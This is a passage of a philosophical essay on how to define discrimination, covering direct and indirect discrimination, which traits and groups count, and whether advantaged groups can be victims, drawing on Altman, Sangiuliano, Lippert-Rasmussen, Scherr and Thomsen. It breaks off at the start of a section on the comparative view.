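# Discrimination as group-based unequal treatment, and the choice of comparison group

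## What does it mean to discriminate against someone?

Discrimination, in the broad sense from which most philosophers start, means disadvantaging someone because of a trait that they have or that others think they have, such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. Six of the core international human rights documents prohibit it, and most countries have constitutional or statutory rules against it. The human rights documents list forbidden grounds but don't define the word, as Andrew Altman noted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*. Anthony Sangiuliano, whose entry replaced Altman's in April 2026, writes that philosophical work on discrimination has matured mostly over the past decade and now includes separate literatures on indirect discrimination and on algorithms.

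On what Sangiuliano calls the generic definition, an act is discriminatory if and only if it (i) disadvantages the victim (ii) because of (iii) some trait the victim possesses. Sangiuliano uses the example of an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women. The firing meets all three conditions because she loses her job, his dislike of women is the reason, and she is a woman. Policies can also fit the definition, such as a standing practice of firing every female employee.

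Philosophers dispute each of the three parts.

### Disadvantage

Suppose the dismissed woman soon finds a better-paid job. Her life as a whole has gone better, but the firing still looks like discrimination. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* (2014), distinguishes local disadvantage, a loss in one respect such as this job, from global disadvantage, a loss overall. One can then say that the woman was disadvantaged locally but not globally, and that local disadvantage is enough for the firing to count as discrimination.

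Cases where the victim seems to lose nothing are harder. A ban on women in dangerous jobs may protect the women it excludes. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that discrimination doesn't require disadvantage. Others answer that the excluded women lose authority over a decision that was theirs to make. Lippert-Rasmussen describes a homophobic employer who picks a straight applicant over a better-qualified gay one, but has to hire the gay applicant when the straight one withdraws. He counts the first decision as discrimination because the employer treated the gay applicant disadvantageously, even though the outcome did the applicant no harm.

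Disadvantage usually means relative disadvantage, which is being worse off than someone else, whatever one's absolute position. A comparator is the real or imagined individual whose treatment is compared with that of the complainant, the person who alleges discrimination. A comparison group is the set of people whose treatment is the baseline for measuring a whole group's disadvantage.

### "Because of"

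The second part has two readings, and much of the later argument depends on which one a writer has in mind.

On the motivational reading, the employer must see the woman as a woman, and this must be among his reasons for firing her. It need not be his only reason or his main one. An employer who fires a woman of a certain age because he expects a pregnancy, and wants a full staff at all times, still discriminates by sex. An employer can also discriminate when he is wrong about the trait, or when the trait is somebody else's, as when he fires a white worker for being married to a Black person. Nor does he have to think badly of the group. Sangiuliano points out that firing the woman would be discrimination even if the employer believed that women had a higher moral status than other people.

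Implicit bias is a problem for this reading. An employer may sincerely deny being prejudiced and yet react to women by a reflex he neither notices nor controls, and it is awkward to call that reflex one of his reasons. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson replies that the employer's representation of someone as a woman can be a tacit reason. His reply makes conscious and unconscious discrimination the same kind of act, which fits poorly with the common view that people are more responsible for the conscious kind.

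On the explanatory reading, the question is whether the woman's sex causally explains the loss of her job, whatever the employer was thinking. The standard counterfactual test is whether she would still have lost the job if she were not a woman and everything else were the same. If she would have kept it, her sex explains the firing.

The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the woman had also leaked trade secrets, and a more senior manager would have fired her for that anyway. She would then have lost her job even if she had been a man, so under the test her employer did not discriminate, despite having acted on her sex. Causal explanations can also include distant causes. Suppose a landlord turns away a tenant out of dislike for the tenant's religion, which the tenant learned from his parents and they learned from theirs. The grandparents' teaching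 is part of what explains the refusal, but it would be strange to say that the landlord refused him because of it.

### Which traits count

On the broadest view, any trait can be the basis for discrimination, even having been born in a pink hospital. Standard accounts require membership in a socially salient group, meaning a group whose perceived membership shapes how people interact in many areas of life. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, calls this narrower kind group discrimination. His generic sense of discrimination requires less than Sangiuliano's, since it means only differentiating.

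### The neutral and the moralised sense

The generic definition of discrimination does not make it wrong. A director casting a film about Black lives in Harlem may treat applicants differently by race, and many people see no injustice in that. In this neutral sense of the word, one can say without contradiction that an act was discrimination and was justified. Much political and legal argument uses a moralised sense, in which discrimination is wrong by definition, so calling it justified is a contradiction. Altman points out that "discrimination is wrong" is therefore an empty truth in the moralised sense and a real moral claim in the neutral one.

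His own moralised definition has two conditions. The act must wrongfully impose a relative disadvantage on people based on their membership of a socially salient group, and its wrongfulness must rest at least partly on that membership. The second condition excludes acts that are wrong only for an unrelated reason, such as a broken promise.

The difference between the neutral and moralised senses matters when someone calls a practice discriminatory. Suppose a fire department dismisses everyone under five feet ten inches, a rule that removes more women than men. A critic who calls the rule discriminatory in the neutral sense has only described it and must still argue that it is wrong. The department can accept the description and defend the rule on grounds of safety. If the critic uses the moralised sense, the department has to deny that the rule is discriminatory, so a disagreement about how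 tall a firefighter needs to be becomes a disagreement about whether the rule is discrimination. Philosophers disagree in the same way, though they may agree on every fact about the department. Some hold that the rule is not indirectly discriminatory if the needs of fire safety outweigh the burden on women, while others hold that it is then indirectly discriminatory but justified.

The neutral and moralised senses of "discrimination" are easy to confuse because the word carries blame even for people who define it neutrally. Sangiuliano calls this a priming effect, in which the label works as an allegation, or at least a presumption, of wrongdoing. An accuser can therefore show that an act is discrimination in the neutral sense and have it condemned as if it were discrimination in the moralised sense. Lippert-Rasmussen has proposed a definition that makes use of the association with wrongdoing,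 so that meeting the definition is "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness". Eidelson prefers to separate the definition of discrimination from the question of whether it is wrong. He argues that if philosophers narrow the definition to acts that strike them as wrong, they bring in unexamined moral judgments. Eidelson's approach seems safer for someone who wants to assess a practice and not just name it, because it makes the moral argument explicit.

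### Direct and indirect discrimination

In 2002, an employee at a bar in a Romanian town refused to serve several Roma men and pointed to a sign that read "We do not serve Roma." A Romanian tribunal ruled that the men were victims of unlawful direct discrimination. Direct discrimination means disadvantaging someone because one regards them as having a particular trait, in this case being Roma. The nearest term in American law is disparate treatment.

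Most cases are less open. Altman also counts it as discrimination when an employer hires women only for certain jobs because of unwarranted views about their abilities, even if he means to help them. He also includes the literacy tests of the Jim Crow South, which did not mention race but which officials adopted to keep Black citizens from voting.

In their encyclopedia entries, Sangiuliano and Altman disagree about how to classify discrimination with a hidden aim of this sort. Sangiuliano describes an employer who wants to exclude women and hides this behind a height rule, and he calls it intentional *indirect* discrimination. Altman's treatment of the literacy tests implies that it is direct, and Lippert-Rasmussen says the same of a height requirement used to exclude women. Sangiuliano's own criterion seems to make it direct too. He counts discrimination as direct when a representation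 of the victim's trait is part of what explains the disadvantage, and the employer's thoughts about women are the reason the height rule exists.

The standard example of indirect discrimination is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, a company in North Carolina, required all applicants for jobs or transfers to have a high school diploma or a passing score on a standardised intelligence test. Because North Carolina had long given Black children a grossly inferior education in segregated schools, the requirements disqualified Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to success in the job. In the opinion, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*,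 the justices wrote that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on discrimination at work, forbids practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation".

Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Legal systems differ on what counts as adequate. The justices in *Griggs* looked for a connection to job performance, while the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the policy has a legitimate aim and uses means reasonably proportionate to it. According to Altman, the various tests share the idea that a rule needs justification if it falls more heavily on one race, but not if it happens to fall more heavily on people with long toenails.

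Lippert-Rasmussen defines a policy, practice or act as indirectly discriminatory against a group if and only if it neither explicitly targets the group's members nor aims to disadvantage them, it does disadvantage them, and the disadvantages are disproportionate. Direct discrimination does involve explicit targeting or an aim to disadvantage, but it needs no bad outcome, as the case of the gay applicant showed, and no disproportion. He imagines a country that will fall into civil war unless its established church refuses to appoint women. The church still discriminates directly when it turns women away, though it has a morally weighty reason. On his definition, a neutral rule with the same effect and the same reason would not be discrimination at all.

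He also denies that indirect discrimination is always unjust. Suppose humanities faculties use a language test that keeps out many immigrants. These immigrants study law, medicine or engineering instead, and end up with better lives than everyone else. The test disadvantages them within the humanities, but it would be hard to find an injustice to immigrants in the overall result.

### Whether indirect discrimination is discrimination

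Several philosophers think that indirect discrimination should not be called discrimination. Iris Marion Young wanted to reserve "discrimination" for intentional and explicit policies of exclusion or preference, and to use "oppression" for the outcomes that social structures routinely produce. Matt Cavanagh argued that people who object to how jobs are distributed across races and sexes are objecting to an effect that could equally have causes other than discrimination. Eidelson thinks the term "indirect discrimination" is useful only as "a piece of legal jargon". He says the word "discrimination" inescapably suggests an agent who is sensitive to some feature of a person and treats that person differently because of it, so using it for anything else hinders clear communication.

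Altman traces much of the dispute to the double meaning of "because of". North Carolina gave Black children worse schools because of their race in the sense that officials based their decisions on race. Duke Power turned away Black applicants because of their race only in the sense that race, together with the history of the schools, explains who failed to qualify. If these are two different relations, the two kinds of discrimination may have only the phrase in common.

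The reply is that both kinds hold a trait against people. On the explanatory reading, Sangiuliano writes, direct and indirect discrimination are continuous because the victim's trait explains the disadvantage in each. They differ only in whether the explanation involves somebody's representation of the trait. This answers the charge that the two kinds share only a name, but only for those who accept the explanatory reading. Eidelson argues against it with the example of a state that fails to increase funding for middle schools, leaving already marginalised children further behind. Their group membership helps to explain their loss, so the reading implies that the state discriminates, which Eidelson thinks is plainly false. Defenders of the reading can accept this implication more easily if they use "discrimination" neutrally rather than as a condemnation, though it stretches the word a long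 way.

Cook (2015), in *Discrimination Revised*, argues that direct discriminators also respond to a further trait that they associate with the group. The American judges who denied Dred Scott his freedom in 1857 acted on a belief that Black people were morally inferior, and not on his race alone. Cook compares this with the case of Nuala Crilly in Northern Ireland. A community partnership rejected her because it required two years' paid experience within the previous five, and she had spent six years away from paid work looking after children, while volunteering in the field. In both cases, Cook says, the decision-makers acted on a trait with a marked link to a group. The similarity is real but limited, since the judges attributed inferiority to Scott because he was Black, whereas the partnership looked at Crilly's actual work record. Eidelson insists on this difference.

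The critics need not oppose laws like Title VII. Eidelson himself sees a case for banning practices that widen group inequality, to open opportunities to subordinated groups. Some writers defend calling these practices "discrimination" because the blame attached to the word helps win public support for banning them.

US Justice Department lawyers went further in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion dated 9 June. They told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator of workplace discrimination, to treat unequal effects as evidence of intentional discrimination and not as a ground of liability in themselves. They acknowledged that the Supreme Court had read the statute differently in *Griggs* and that Congress had acquiesced in that reading in 1991. They mainly object that employers who fear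 liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race. The opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes, and workers can still bring such claims. The commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

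The Supreme Court has also taken up a case that is the reverse of *Griggs*, because the plaintiffs allege a motive but the disadvantage is in doubt. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, accuse the school district of designing a race-neutral admissions policy for four selective schools to disadvantage Asian American children. A court dismissed the suit because Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. In October 2026 the justices agreed to decide whether a group that says a neutral policy targets it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

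## Must the treatment rest on group membership, and which groups count?

The parents in Montgomery County allege discrimination against Asian American children, and nobody disputes that a school can discriminate by race. It is less obvious whether a school discriminates if it turns children away for a trait that no statute mentions and hardly anyone notices. Many sociologists and philosophers would say this isn't discrimination, or not the kind worth studying, because discrimination means treating people as members of a group. Others think the definition works better without referring to groups.

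### Ascribed collective identity

The German sociologist Albert Scherr gives a group-based definition of discrimination in the opening essay of *Antidiskriminierung* (2016), by Scherr, Lembke and colleagues. He defines it as the use of categorical (supposedly clear-cut) distinctions to produce and justify unequal treatment that results in social disadvantage.

The process begins when people sort strangers into a category such as "migrants". Unlike the members of a football club, most migrants have never met one another. Scherr calls such a category an "abstract group", a term he takes from the sociologist Georg Simmel (1908). People then attribute to everyone in the category, without knowing them individually, a collective identity and characteristics that supposedly distinguish them from the majority. Once people believe in these shared characteristics, any disadvantage the group suffers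 looks like a natural result of its difference. If employers think that migrants as such are unreliable, for example, high unemployment among migrants seems to need no further explanation and doesn't look unjust.

This helps to explain how people who believe in equality can still discriminate. Scherr gives the example of Thomas Jefferson, who wrote most of the American Declaration of Independence and also kept slaves. Scherr argues that Jefferson could do both because people at the time did not regard Black Americans as human beings of equal worth and so considered slavery justified.

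Scherr treats grouping people as part of discrimination, not as a neutral fact that precedes it. When people see someone mainly as a member of a category, they stop seeing that person as an individual who makes their own decisions. He also denies that racial or ethnic discrimination grows out of earlier conflicts between existing groups. People have to believe that "we" and "the others" are separate collectives before they can experience their dealings as a conflict between groups.

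He distinguishes group categories from person categories. His group categories include "Jews", "migrants", "Muslims" and "Sinti and Roma", to whom people attribute a collective identity that sets them apart from the majority society. His person categories include "women", "disabled people", "the mentally ill" and "criminals". People assume that each individual in these categories has some problematic characteristic, and compare them with a supposedly normal citizen who is healthy, obeys the law and has a job. For example, an employer might reject a Muslim applicant because he thinks Muslims have a foreign culture, and a disabled applicant because he thinks there is something wrong with her personally.

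Baumann and Rumberger (2018) brought the definition into computer science in *State of the Art in Fair ML*, a survey of ways to stop machine-learning systems from discriminating. Their wording follows Scherr's closely, including the description of abstract groups of strangers with an assumed collective identity. They add that people base this assumption on unsubstantiated information or on experience with a small part of the group. But they list "jews", "migrants" and "women" together as examples of abstract groups and omit Scherr's person categories.

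This may not be a great loss, since Scherr doesn't keep the two kinds of category strictly apart himself. He later mentions the sexes alongside ethnic groups and "races" as supposedly uniform collectives. It seems more important that Baumann and Rumberger define discrimination as using distinctions to *justify* unequal treatment, while Scherr's definition also includes using them to *produce* it. An employer who throws out every application with a Turkish surname uses a category to produce unequal treatment, whether or not he justifies it. Programs that sort applications typically output no justification, so the shorter definition fits the survey's subject less well than Scherr's.

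Scherr presents his definition only as a formal starting point, and some of the cases he discusses don't fit it easily. He counts it as discrimination when an employer who has no prejudice uses skin colour or sex to estimate qualities that would take too long to check. That employer still ascribes something to a group. But Scherr also counts it as institutional discrimination when German schools treat native command of German as the normal case and make no provision for pupils with another first language, even if no teacher holds a stereotype about anyone. Schools can do this without ascribing anything to a group, so an ascribed collective identity can't be a necessary part of everything Scherr calls discrimination.

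### Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of group discrimination

Scherr describes how a society comes to treat a whole category of people as inferior. Philosophers more often ask whether a particular act was discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of group discrimination is meant to answer that question. Loi and Heitz (2022) give the full definition and explain the reasons for its clauses in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*

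Suppose that a landlord, X, refuses to rent a flat to Y and rents it to Z. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, X discriminates against Y in relation to Z if and only if all of the following are true:

1. There is a property P that Y has and Z lacks, or that X believes Y has and Z lacks.
2. X treats Y worse than Z.
3. X does so because Y has P and Z lacks it, or because X believes this.
4. P is the property of belonging to a certain socially salient group, and Z does not belong to it.
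5. Either there are many acts of this type and they make people with P (or some of them) worse off relative to others, or many acts of this type would do so, or X acts out of animosity towards people with P or a belief that they are inferior or should not mix with others.

The references to belief in clauses 1 and 3 allow for mistakes about the trait, as when the landlord turns Y away because he wrongly believes Y is Muslim. The clauses also cover cases where Y has the trait and X has no belief about it. Loi and Heitz therefore think a black person can suffer indirect discrimination under a rule that unjustifiably makes some advantage harder for black people to get.

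The definition doesn't clearly cover an employer who fires a white worker for being married to a Black person. The employer knows the worker is white, so the property P can't be "being Black". The firing meets clause 4 only if people married to Black people are a socially salient group. They may be such a group where interracial marriage is strongly taboo, but the firing looks like racial discrimination elsewhere too.

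Clause 5 is there because the first four are too broad. A heterosexual man who turns down sexual advances from men, but not from women, treats men worse because they are men, yet few people would call that discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that gay people would be no better off relative to others if heterosexual men stopped rejecting people who don't attract them, so the parts of clause 5 about harm don't apply. The man does discriminate if he acts out of hostility to gay people or thinks them inferior.

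Lippert-Rasmussen's critics object mainly to clause 4, which requires the group to be socially salient. Suppose an employer prefers applicants with green eyes to those with brown. He treats the brown-eyed applicants worse because of a property they have, and if many employers did the same, brown-eyed people would be worse off relative to others. His conduct meets every clause except clause 4, because eye colour makes little difference to how people deal with one another and so does not mark out a socially salient group. Lippert-Rasmussen still makes social salience part of group discrimination in his 2025 book.

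### Four views of which traits count

Ferracioli offers a counterexample in her review of *Born Free and Equal?*, the book in which Lippert-Rasmussen set out the definition. Yvonne and Zack apply for a job at a university. Xavier, who chairs the search committee, has a peculiar dislike of people with attached ear lobes, and Zack has them. Xavier thinks Zack's CV is slightly better but hires Yvonne because he is afraid of feeling uncomfortable around Zack. People with attached ear lobes aren't a socially salient group, but Ferracioli thinks Xavier discriminated against Zack in the sense that matters.

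Whether she is right depends on which traits can be grounds for discrimination. The views that Sangiuliano discusses fall into four families. On the unrestricted view, any trait can be a ground. Other philosophers count only traits that are irrelevant to the decision, or traits that are immutable, meaning that people can't help having them. Lippert-Rasmussen holds the social salience view. On the group disadvantage view, only groups that are badly off, or that have a history of disadvantage or frequent discrimination, can be victims.

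The table applies these views to Zack and three other people: an applicant who loses a job to the boss's nephew, a student whom a university rejects for low intelligence, and a white applicant whom an employer rejects for being white. Each entry shows whether the decision counts as discrimination.

| Reason for the decision | Any trait | Irrelevant or immutable traits | Socially salient groups | Disadvantaged groups only |
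|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached ear lobes | Yes | Yes on both tests | No | No |
| Not being a relative of the boss | Yes | Yes on both tests | No | No |
| Low intelligence | Yes | Not irrelevant, but probably immutable | Doubtful | Yes |
| Being white | Yes | Yes on both tests | Yes | No |

Defenders of the unrestricted view often appeal to irrelevance. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to make a profit, and so has reason to serve everyone who can pay. A customer's race and star sign are both irrelevant to that goal. If refusing her because of her race is discrimination, then refusing her because she is a Scorpio seems to be discrimination too.

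Nepotism is a problem for this argument. Being unrelated to the boss is irrelevant to how well someone would do the job, yet most people call hiring one's nephew nepotism rather than discrimination. An employer who chooses between applicants by flipping a coin also relies on something irrelevant, and that doesn't look like discrimination either. A relevant trait can also be a ground for discrimination. If the restaurant's customers are racists who would leave if it hired Black waiters, race becomes relevant to the owner's profits, but refusing to hire Black waiters is still discrimination.

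Lippert-Rasmussen uses nepotism and a case of his own to argue for social salience. In that case, an admissions officer has an odd liking for people from Omaha who did well at sports in high school and live somewhere with an "s" in its name. The officer admits Yvonne, who fits the description, and rejects Zack, who doesn't. Lippert-Rasmussen says this is unjust but not discrimination in the relevant sense, though it would have been if the officer had admitted Yvonne because he preferred whites.

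Readers may agree with him about Omaha and with Ferracioli about ear lobes, though neither trait is salient. This is possibly because the Omaha officer likes something about Yvonne, while Xavier dislikes something about Zack. The boss who hires his nephew also acts out of liking. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an officer who merely likes white people discriminates too, as Lippert-Rasmussen points out.

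Immutability, like irrelevance, is a poor test of which groups count. People can change their religion and marital status, yet discrimination on both grounds is familiar. Altman reports two further examples from the philosopher Bernard Boxill. It is not unjust to deny blind people a driving licence, though they can't help being blind. And if scientists invented a drug that changed skin colour, it would still be unjust to discriminate against people for their colour.

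The social salience view fits ordinary usage better. It excludes nepotism and includes religion, and it explains why people think of race and sex when they hear the word "discrimination". On this view, Xavier did not discriminate against Zack in the relevant sense, however badly he behaved.

The group disadvantage view also excludes Zack. Another difficulty is that it counts people of low intelligence as a disadvantaged group, since low intelligence goes together with poverty. The view therefore implies that a university discriminates against them when it selects students for intelligence, which few people believe.

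### Whether advantaged groups can be victims

Of the four views, only the group disadvantage view is asymmetrical: it protects women but not men, and Black people but not white people. Under the other three, an employer who rejects applicants for being white can be discriminating against them, because race is a salient trait whoever has it. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition is also symmetrical, because white people are a socially salient group and an employer's animosity toward them satisfies clause 5 even if white people in general are doing well.

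Symmetry in this sense doesn't require every discriminatory practice to have victims on both sides. As Altman notes, if a state treats Black people differently from white people, it also treats white people differently from Black people. But American racial segregation didn't discriminate against whites, because it didn't put them at a disadvantage.

Some philosophers reject symmetry. T. M. Scanlon writes that discrimination is "unidirectional", because only a group that has suffered widespread denigration and exclusion can be its victim. He thinks racial discrimination involves prejudiced judgments that many people share and act on, with serious consequences, and not merely one person's peculiar attitudes. On this view, white people in the United States can discriminate against Black people by race, but Black people cannot discriminate against white people by race. The legal scholar Owen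 Fiss based a similar view on the perpetual subordination of specially disadvantaged groups.

Altman replies that members of subordinate groups can also believe that other races are inferior. The Nation of Islam taught that whites were a race of devils, and Malcolm X accepted this before he repudiated it. Members of subordinate groups also sometimes have the power to refuse somebody a job. If a manager refuses to hire white people because he thinks they are morally inferior, it seems wrong to deny that he discriminates against them. Altman adds that the balance of power between groups can shift, and the targets of the same prejudice may then be the weaker group.

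Scanlon's supporters can answer that hostile acts against a dominant group don't add up to a systemic injustice, and that systemic injustices are the main reason for having the concept of discrimination. Altman grants that the acts don't add up to one. He suggests that discrimination against subordinate groups is the central case, but that members of dominant groups can also be victims. Sangiuliano cites recent work by Sommer Degn and Laborde that argues the same about dominant groups. He also acknowledges an opposing intuition that when people think of sex discrimination, they are really thinking of women.

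Altman's position seems better as a definition. It counts the manager's act as discrimination but leaves open how serious the act is compared with similar acts against a group that faces hostility everywhere. On the asymmetrical view, two people who agree about what the manager did and why must still settle which groups in the country are disadvantaged before they can agree on whether he discriminated.

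### Thomsen's case against a group criterion

The social salience and group disadvantage views both limit discrimination to certain groups. Thomsen (2011) argues in *But some groups are more equal than others* that no such limit is defensible. He calls this limit the group criterion and says it usually results in a "prohibited list" of traits. As an example, he cites a European Union campaign that defined discrimination as less favourable treatment because of racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. He finds it curious that the definition omitted sex.

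Thomsen accepts that discrimination requires dividing people up, since nobody can treat people differently without distinguishing between them. He objects to the further idea that only some divisions count and that we can list them in advance. He uses "discrimination" in the moralised sense, so his question is whether people in the listed groups can suffer a kind of wrong that other people can't.

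He argues that although people mostly use the word "discrimination" for race, sex and similar traits, this doesn't show that it must be limited to them. If his employer sacked him because of a dislike of people whose first names begin with F, few listeners would be puzzled to hear him call it discrimination. Listeners would be puzzled if he used the word when nobody had treated him differently or put him at a disadvantage. He adds that if an act is wrong because of certain features, other acts with the same features are wrong too, whatever people call them.

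He then looks for a feature of the listed traits that might set them apart. Irrelevance does not, because a trait's relevance depends on the setting. Race, for example, is irrelevant to most jobs but can be relevant to casting a film. He also quotes the philosopher James Nickel's example of a large construction company whose owners hire only Christians, either because they think Christians work harder or because they want a religious atmosphere. Religion is relevant to their choice given those aims, and Nickel thinks the problem is that the policy is unfair to non-Christians. Irrelevance may help to explain why a particular decision was wrong, but it can't be used to draw up a fixed list of traits.

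Thomsen spends longer on immutability, because it draws on the common idea that people shouldn't suffer for things they aren't responsible for. He takes from Bert Heinrichs a distinction between responsibility for acquiring a trait and responsibility for keeping it. A man left incurably disabled by his own reckless driving is responsible for acquiring his disability but not for keeping it. A woman who is disabled in an accident that wasn't her fault and turns down a cure is responsible only for keeping hers.

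If responsibility for acquiring a trait matters, there can be no general list of traits that count. People can acquire almost any trait involuntarily, so each person would need their own list. Responsibility for keeping a trait would produce a general list, because some traits can be changed and others cannot. But Thomsen finds no good reason why only this kind of responsibility should matter, since philosophers who think it bad for people to suffer because of something they did not choose usually care more about how the person came to have the trait.

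He also doubts that the unfairness depends on whether people are responsible for the trait. When an employer rejects a Black woman for her race, the rejection is unfair because the employer had no business requiring her to be white, not because she can't change her race. People accept a reasonable requirement even if some applicants can never meet it. A baseball team may prefer a left-handed pitcher, and a school may prefer a teacher whose accent the pupils can easily understand.

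The remaining possibility is that the groups on the list matter because of social circumstances. Thomsen considers this the better argument, and he agrees that discrimination against salient groups tends to do extra harm. The philosopher David Wasserman pointed out that each new disadvantage weighs more heavily on people who are already treated badly in many areas of life. Larry Alexander made the related point that people may stop developing their talents if many employers exclude them. A single employer who insists on red-haired staff wouldn't have this effect, because people with brown or blond hair won't think that their prospects in life have changed.

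According to Thomsen, this argument works only if an act becomes discrimination at some threshold of harm and only acts against salient groups ever reach it. He thinks neither claim is plausible. An employer's odd dislike, especially if advertised, might devastate a vulnerable applicant and do more harm than a typical act of racial discrimination. And no one has explained why there should be a threshold.

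Thomsen makes the same objection to Paul Woodruff, who argues that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. Woodruff compared discrimination to walking on the grass, which does harm only if enough people do it. Thomsen replies that a very small harm is still a harm. If single acts of this kind weren't wrong, it would be strange for one more to turn the whole collection into discrimination.

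Thomsen argues that discrimination against salient groups differs from other discrimination only in that it is usually worse and more common, so it deserves more attention. He is undecided whether this is a good enough practical reason to reserve the word "discrimination" for such cases.

### Other doubts about groups

Eidelson (2015) defines discrimination as differential treatment with a special connection to ascribing some property to some people and not to others. The definition doesn't mention groups, and any property counts. In his main example, an employer hires by hair colour in a society where hair colour has no social importance. Eidelson thinks that a definition based on social salience is too narrow because it excludes this employer.

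The philosopher Nethanel Lipshitz, who discussed the subject on the podcast *Elucidations*, thinks wrongful discrimination is wrong because it violates the equality of all human beings, whose interests deserve equal weight. That principle applies to people as individuals, so he sees no reason to ask which group the victim belongs to. He also says that in academic papers from the mid to late 1940s, discrimination could be based on any individual feature, and that the restriction to salient groups came later.

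Lipshitz offers three counterexamples to the salience requirement. Asexual people, who feel little or no sexual attraction, are probably not a socially salient group, but someone who puts them at a disadvantage out of dislike seems to discriminate against them. The same is true of a man who invents a religion with himself as its only member and suffers for practising it. In the third example, someone may have nothing against Black people, women, lesbians or disabled people in general, but be unable to stand a person who is all of these at once, even though the combination is not a salient group in its own right.

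Defenders of social salience could answer much of this by asking whether the *kind* of trait is salient. Religion and sexual orientation each affect social life in many areas, even if one particular religion has a single follower. The woman in the last example combines several traits that are each salient. This test would change Lippert-Rasmussen's clause 4, which refers to membership of a group. It also wouldn't cover Zack's case, because ear shape isn't a salient kind of trait.

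Lipshitz's own view has a different problem. One of the hosts imagines a shopkeeper who, on an impulse he can't explain, charges Lipshitz ten times the normal price for cigarettes. Lipshitz is tempted to call this discrimination, because the shopkeeper treats Lipshitz's interest in saving money as less important than other customers' interests. But if this counts as discrimination, the victim's traits play no part in the definition, and it becomes hard to distinguish discrimination from any other way of treating someone as less important than others.

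Lipshitz can still explain why discrimination by race is usually worse than discrimination by surname. Because of its history, racial discrimination more clearly expresses the belief that some people are inferior. It also adds to the subordination of a group that is already badly off. Both points are about how bad an act is, and he denies that they determine whether it is discrimination.

### What the group requirement is for

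Altman objects to Eidelson that a definition of discrimination without groups covers too much. Murderers fail to respect their victims as persons, and most of them see some difference between the victim and other people. Yet people don't usually describe a murder as discrimination unless it is a hate crime. Or suppose a thief robs one house and spares the house next door because its owner locked the windows. He has distinguished between two people and wronged one of them, but the fact that he distinguished between them seems morally irrelevant.

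Someone who holds the unrestricted view could accept that the thief discriminates, in the neutral sense, and add that there is little reason to mention it. Altman asks why people need the concept of discrimination at all, given that they already have words for murder and theft. He answers that in the first half of the twentieth century, moral thinkers increasingly recognized that many of the largest injustices in history had a common structure. People identified certain members of society as belonging to a group, consistently denigrated them, and imposed serious disadvantages on them. The concept of discrimination draws attention to that structure, and an employer with a peculiar taste in hair is at most a marginal case of it.

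Lippert-Rasmussen defends his definition on similar grounds. He grants that an employer who acts on an odd preference may behave as badly, and have as corrupt a character, as one who discriminates by race. He leaves such employers out because their preferences are so unusual that acting on them rarely does serious harm. Thomsen acknowledges that his own argument doesn't refute this position, since Lippert-Rasmussen never claimed that there was a sharp moral line between the two employers.

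This defence makes it harder to call the definition morally neutral. Hellman (2014), in another review of *Born Free and Equal?*, asks how Lippert-Rasmussen can exclude an employer who rejects a woman for her freckles without relying on some theory of what makes discrimination wrong. If his reason is that such cases rarely do serious harm, he is relying on a moral judgment about which cases matter. Hellman suggests that it might be better to begin with clear cases, such as racial segregation in American public institutions before the 1960s, develop an account of what was wrong with them, and use that account to decide whether the employer discriminates.

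Indirect discrimination gives a further reason for keeping groups. Thomsen himself raises it with the example of a minimum-height rule that, like the fire department's, excludes more women than men. On the usual analysis, such a rule may discriminate indirectly against women but not directly against short people, because short people are not a group that can suffer discrimination. Without a group criterion, short people count as much as women. If the rule is wrong, the employer then discriminates directly against short people, and there is no longer any special reason to mention women.

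Thomsen doesn't think this is a reason to keep the group criterion, since an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute an argument. But the conclusion is still hard to accept. Any rule that selects some people and rejects others will reject more people from some sets than from others, and a set can be as arbitrary as people whose surnames begin with T. An investigator checking a rule for unequal effects must therefore first decide which sets to compare, and could choose the socially salient ones. The choice is harder when an algorithm forms its own groups, which may not have names.

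It therefore seems reasonable to keep both concepts. Xavier discriminates against Zack in the generic sense and may seriously wrong him. Group discrimination is the more useful concept for finding patterns across many decisions. Thomsen shows that its boundary doesn't mark where unequal treatment becomes wrong, but an investigator can use the concept without believing that it does.

Lawmakers have to draw a boundary somewhere, and their reasons for where they draw it may differ from those of philosophers. Foran (2022), in *Grounding unlawful discrimination*, looks for features the legally protected grounds have in common, to understand what the law is for. Thomsen thinks statutes should rely less on lists of groups and specify in more detail which kinds of treatment they forbid in which situations.

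Some lists of protected characteristics are closed and others are open. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act of 2006 has a closed list: race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 prohibits distinctions "of any kind, such as" race, colour, sex or language, and ends its list with "other status". Scherr prefers the open wording because people have repeatedly recognised that a disadvantage their ancestors considered natural was unjust. He also expects the categories to change. As biological racism has lost respectability, he writes, people increasingly cite culture to explain and justify the disadvantages of migrants.

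## Must someone else have been treated better?

Most philosophers think that a person is discriminated against only if they are treated worse than other people are, or would be. On this comparative view, treating everyone equally badly is not discrimination. The view fits most familiar cases, but it runs into difficulty when there is nobody to compare the complainant with.

### The comparative view

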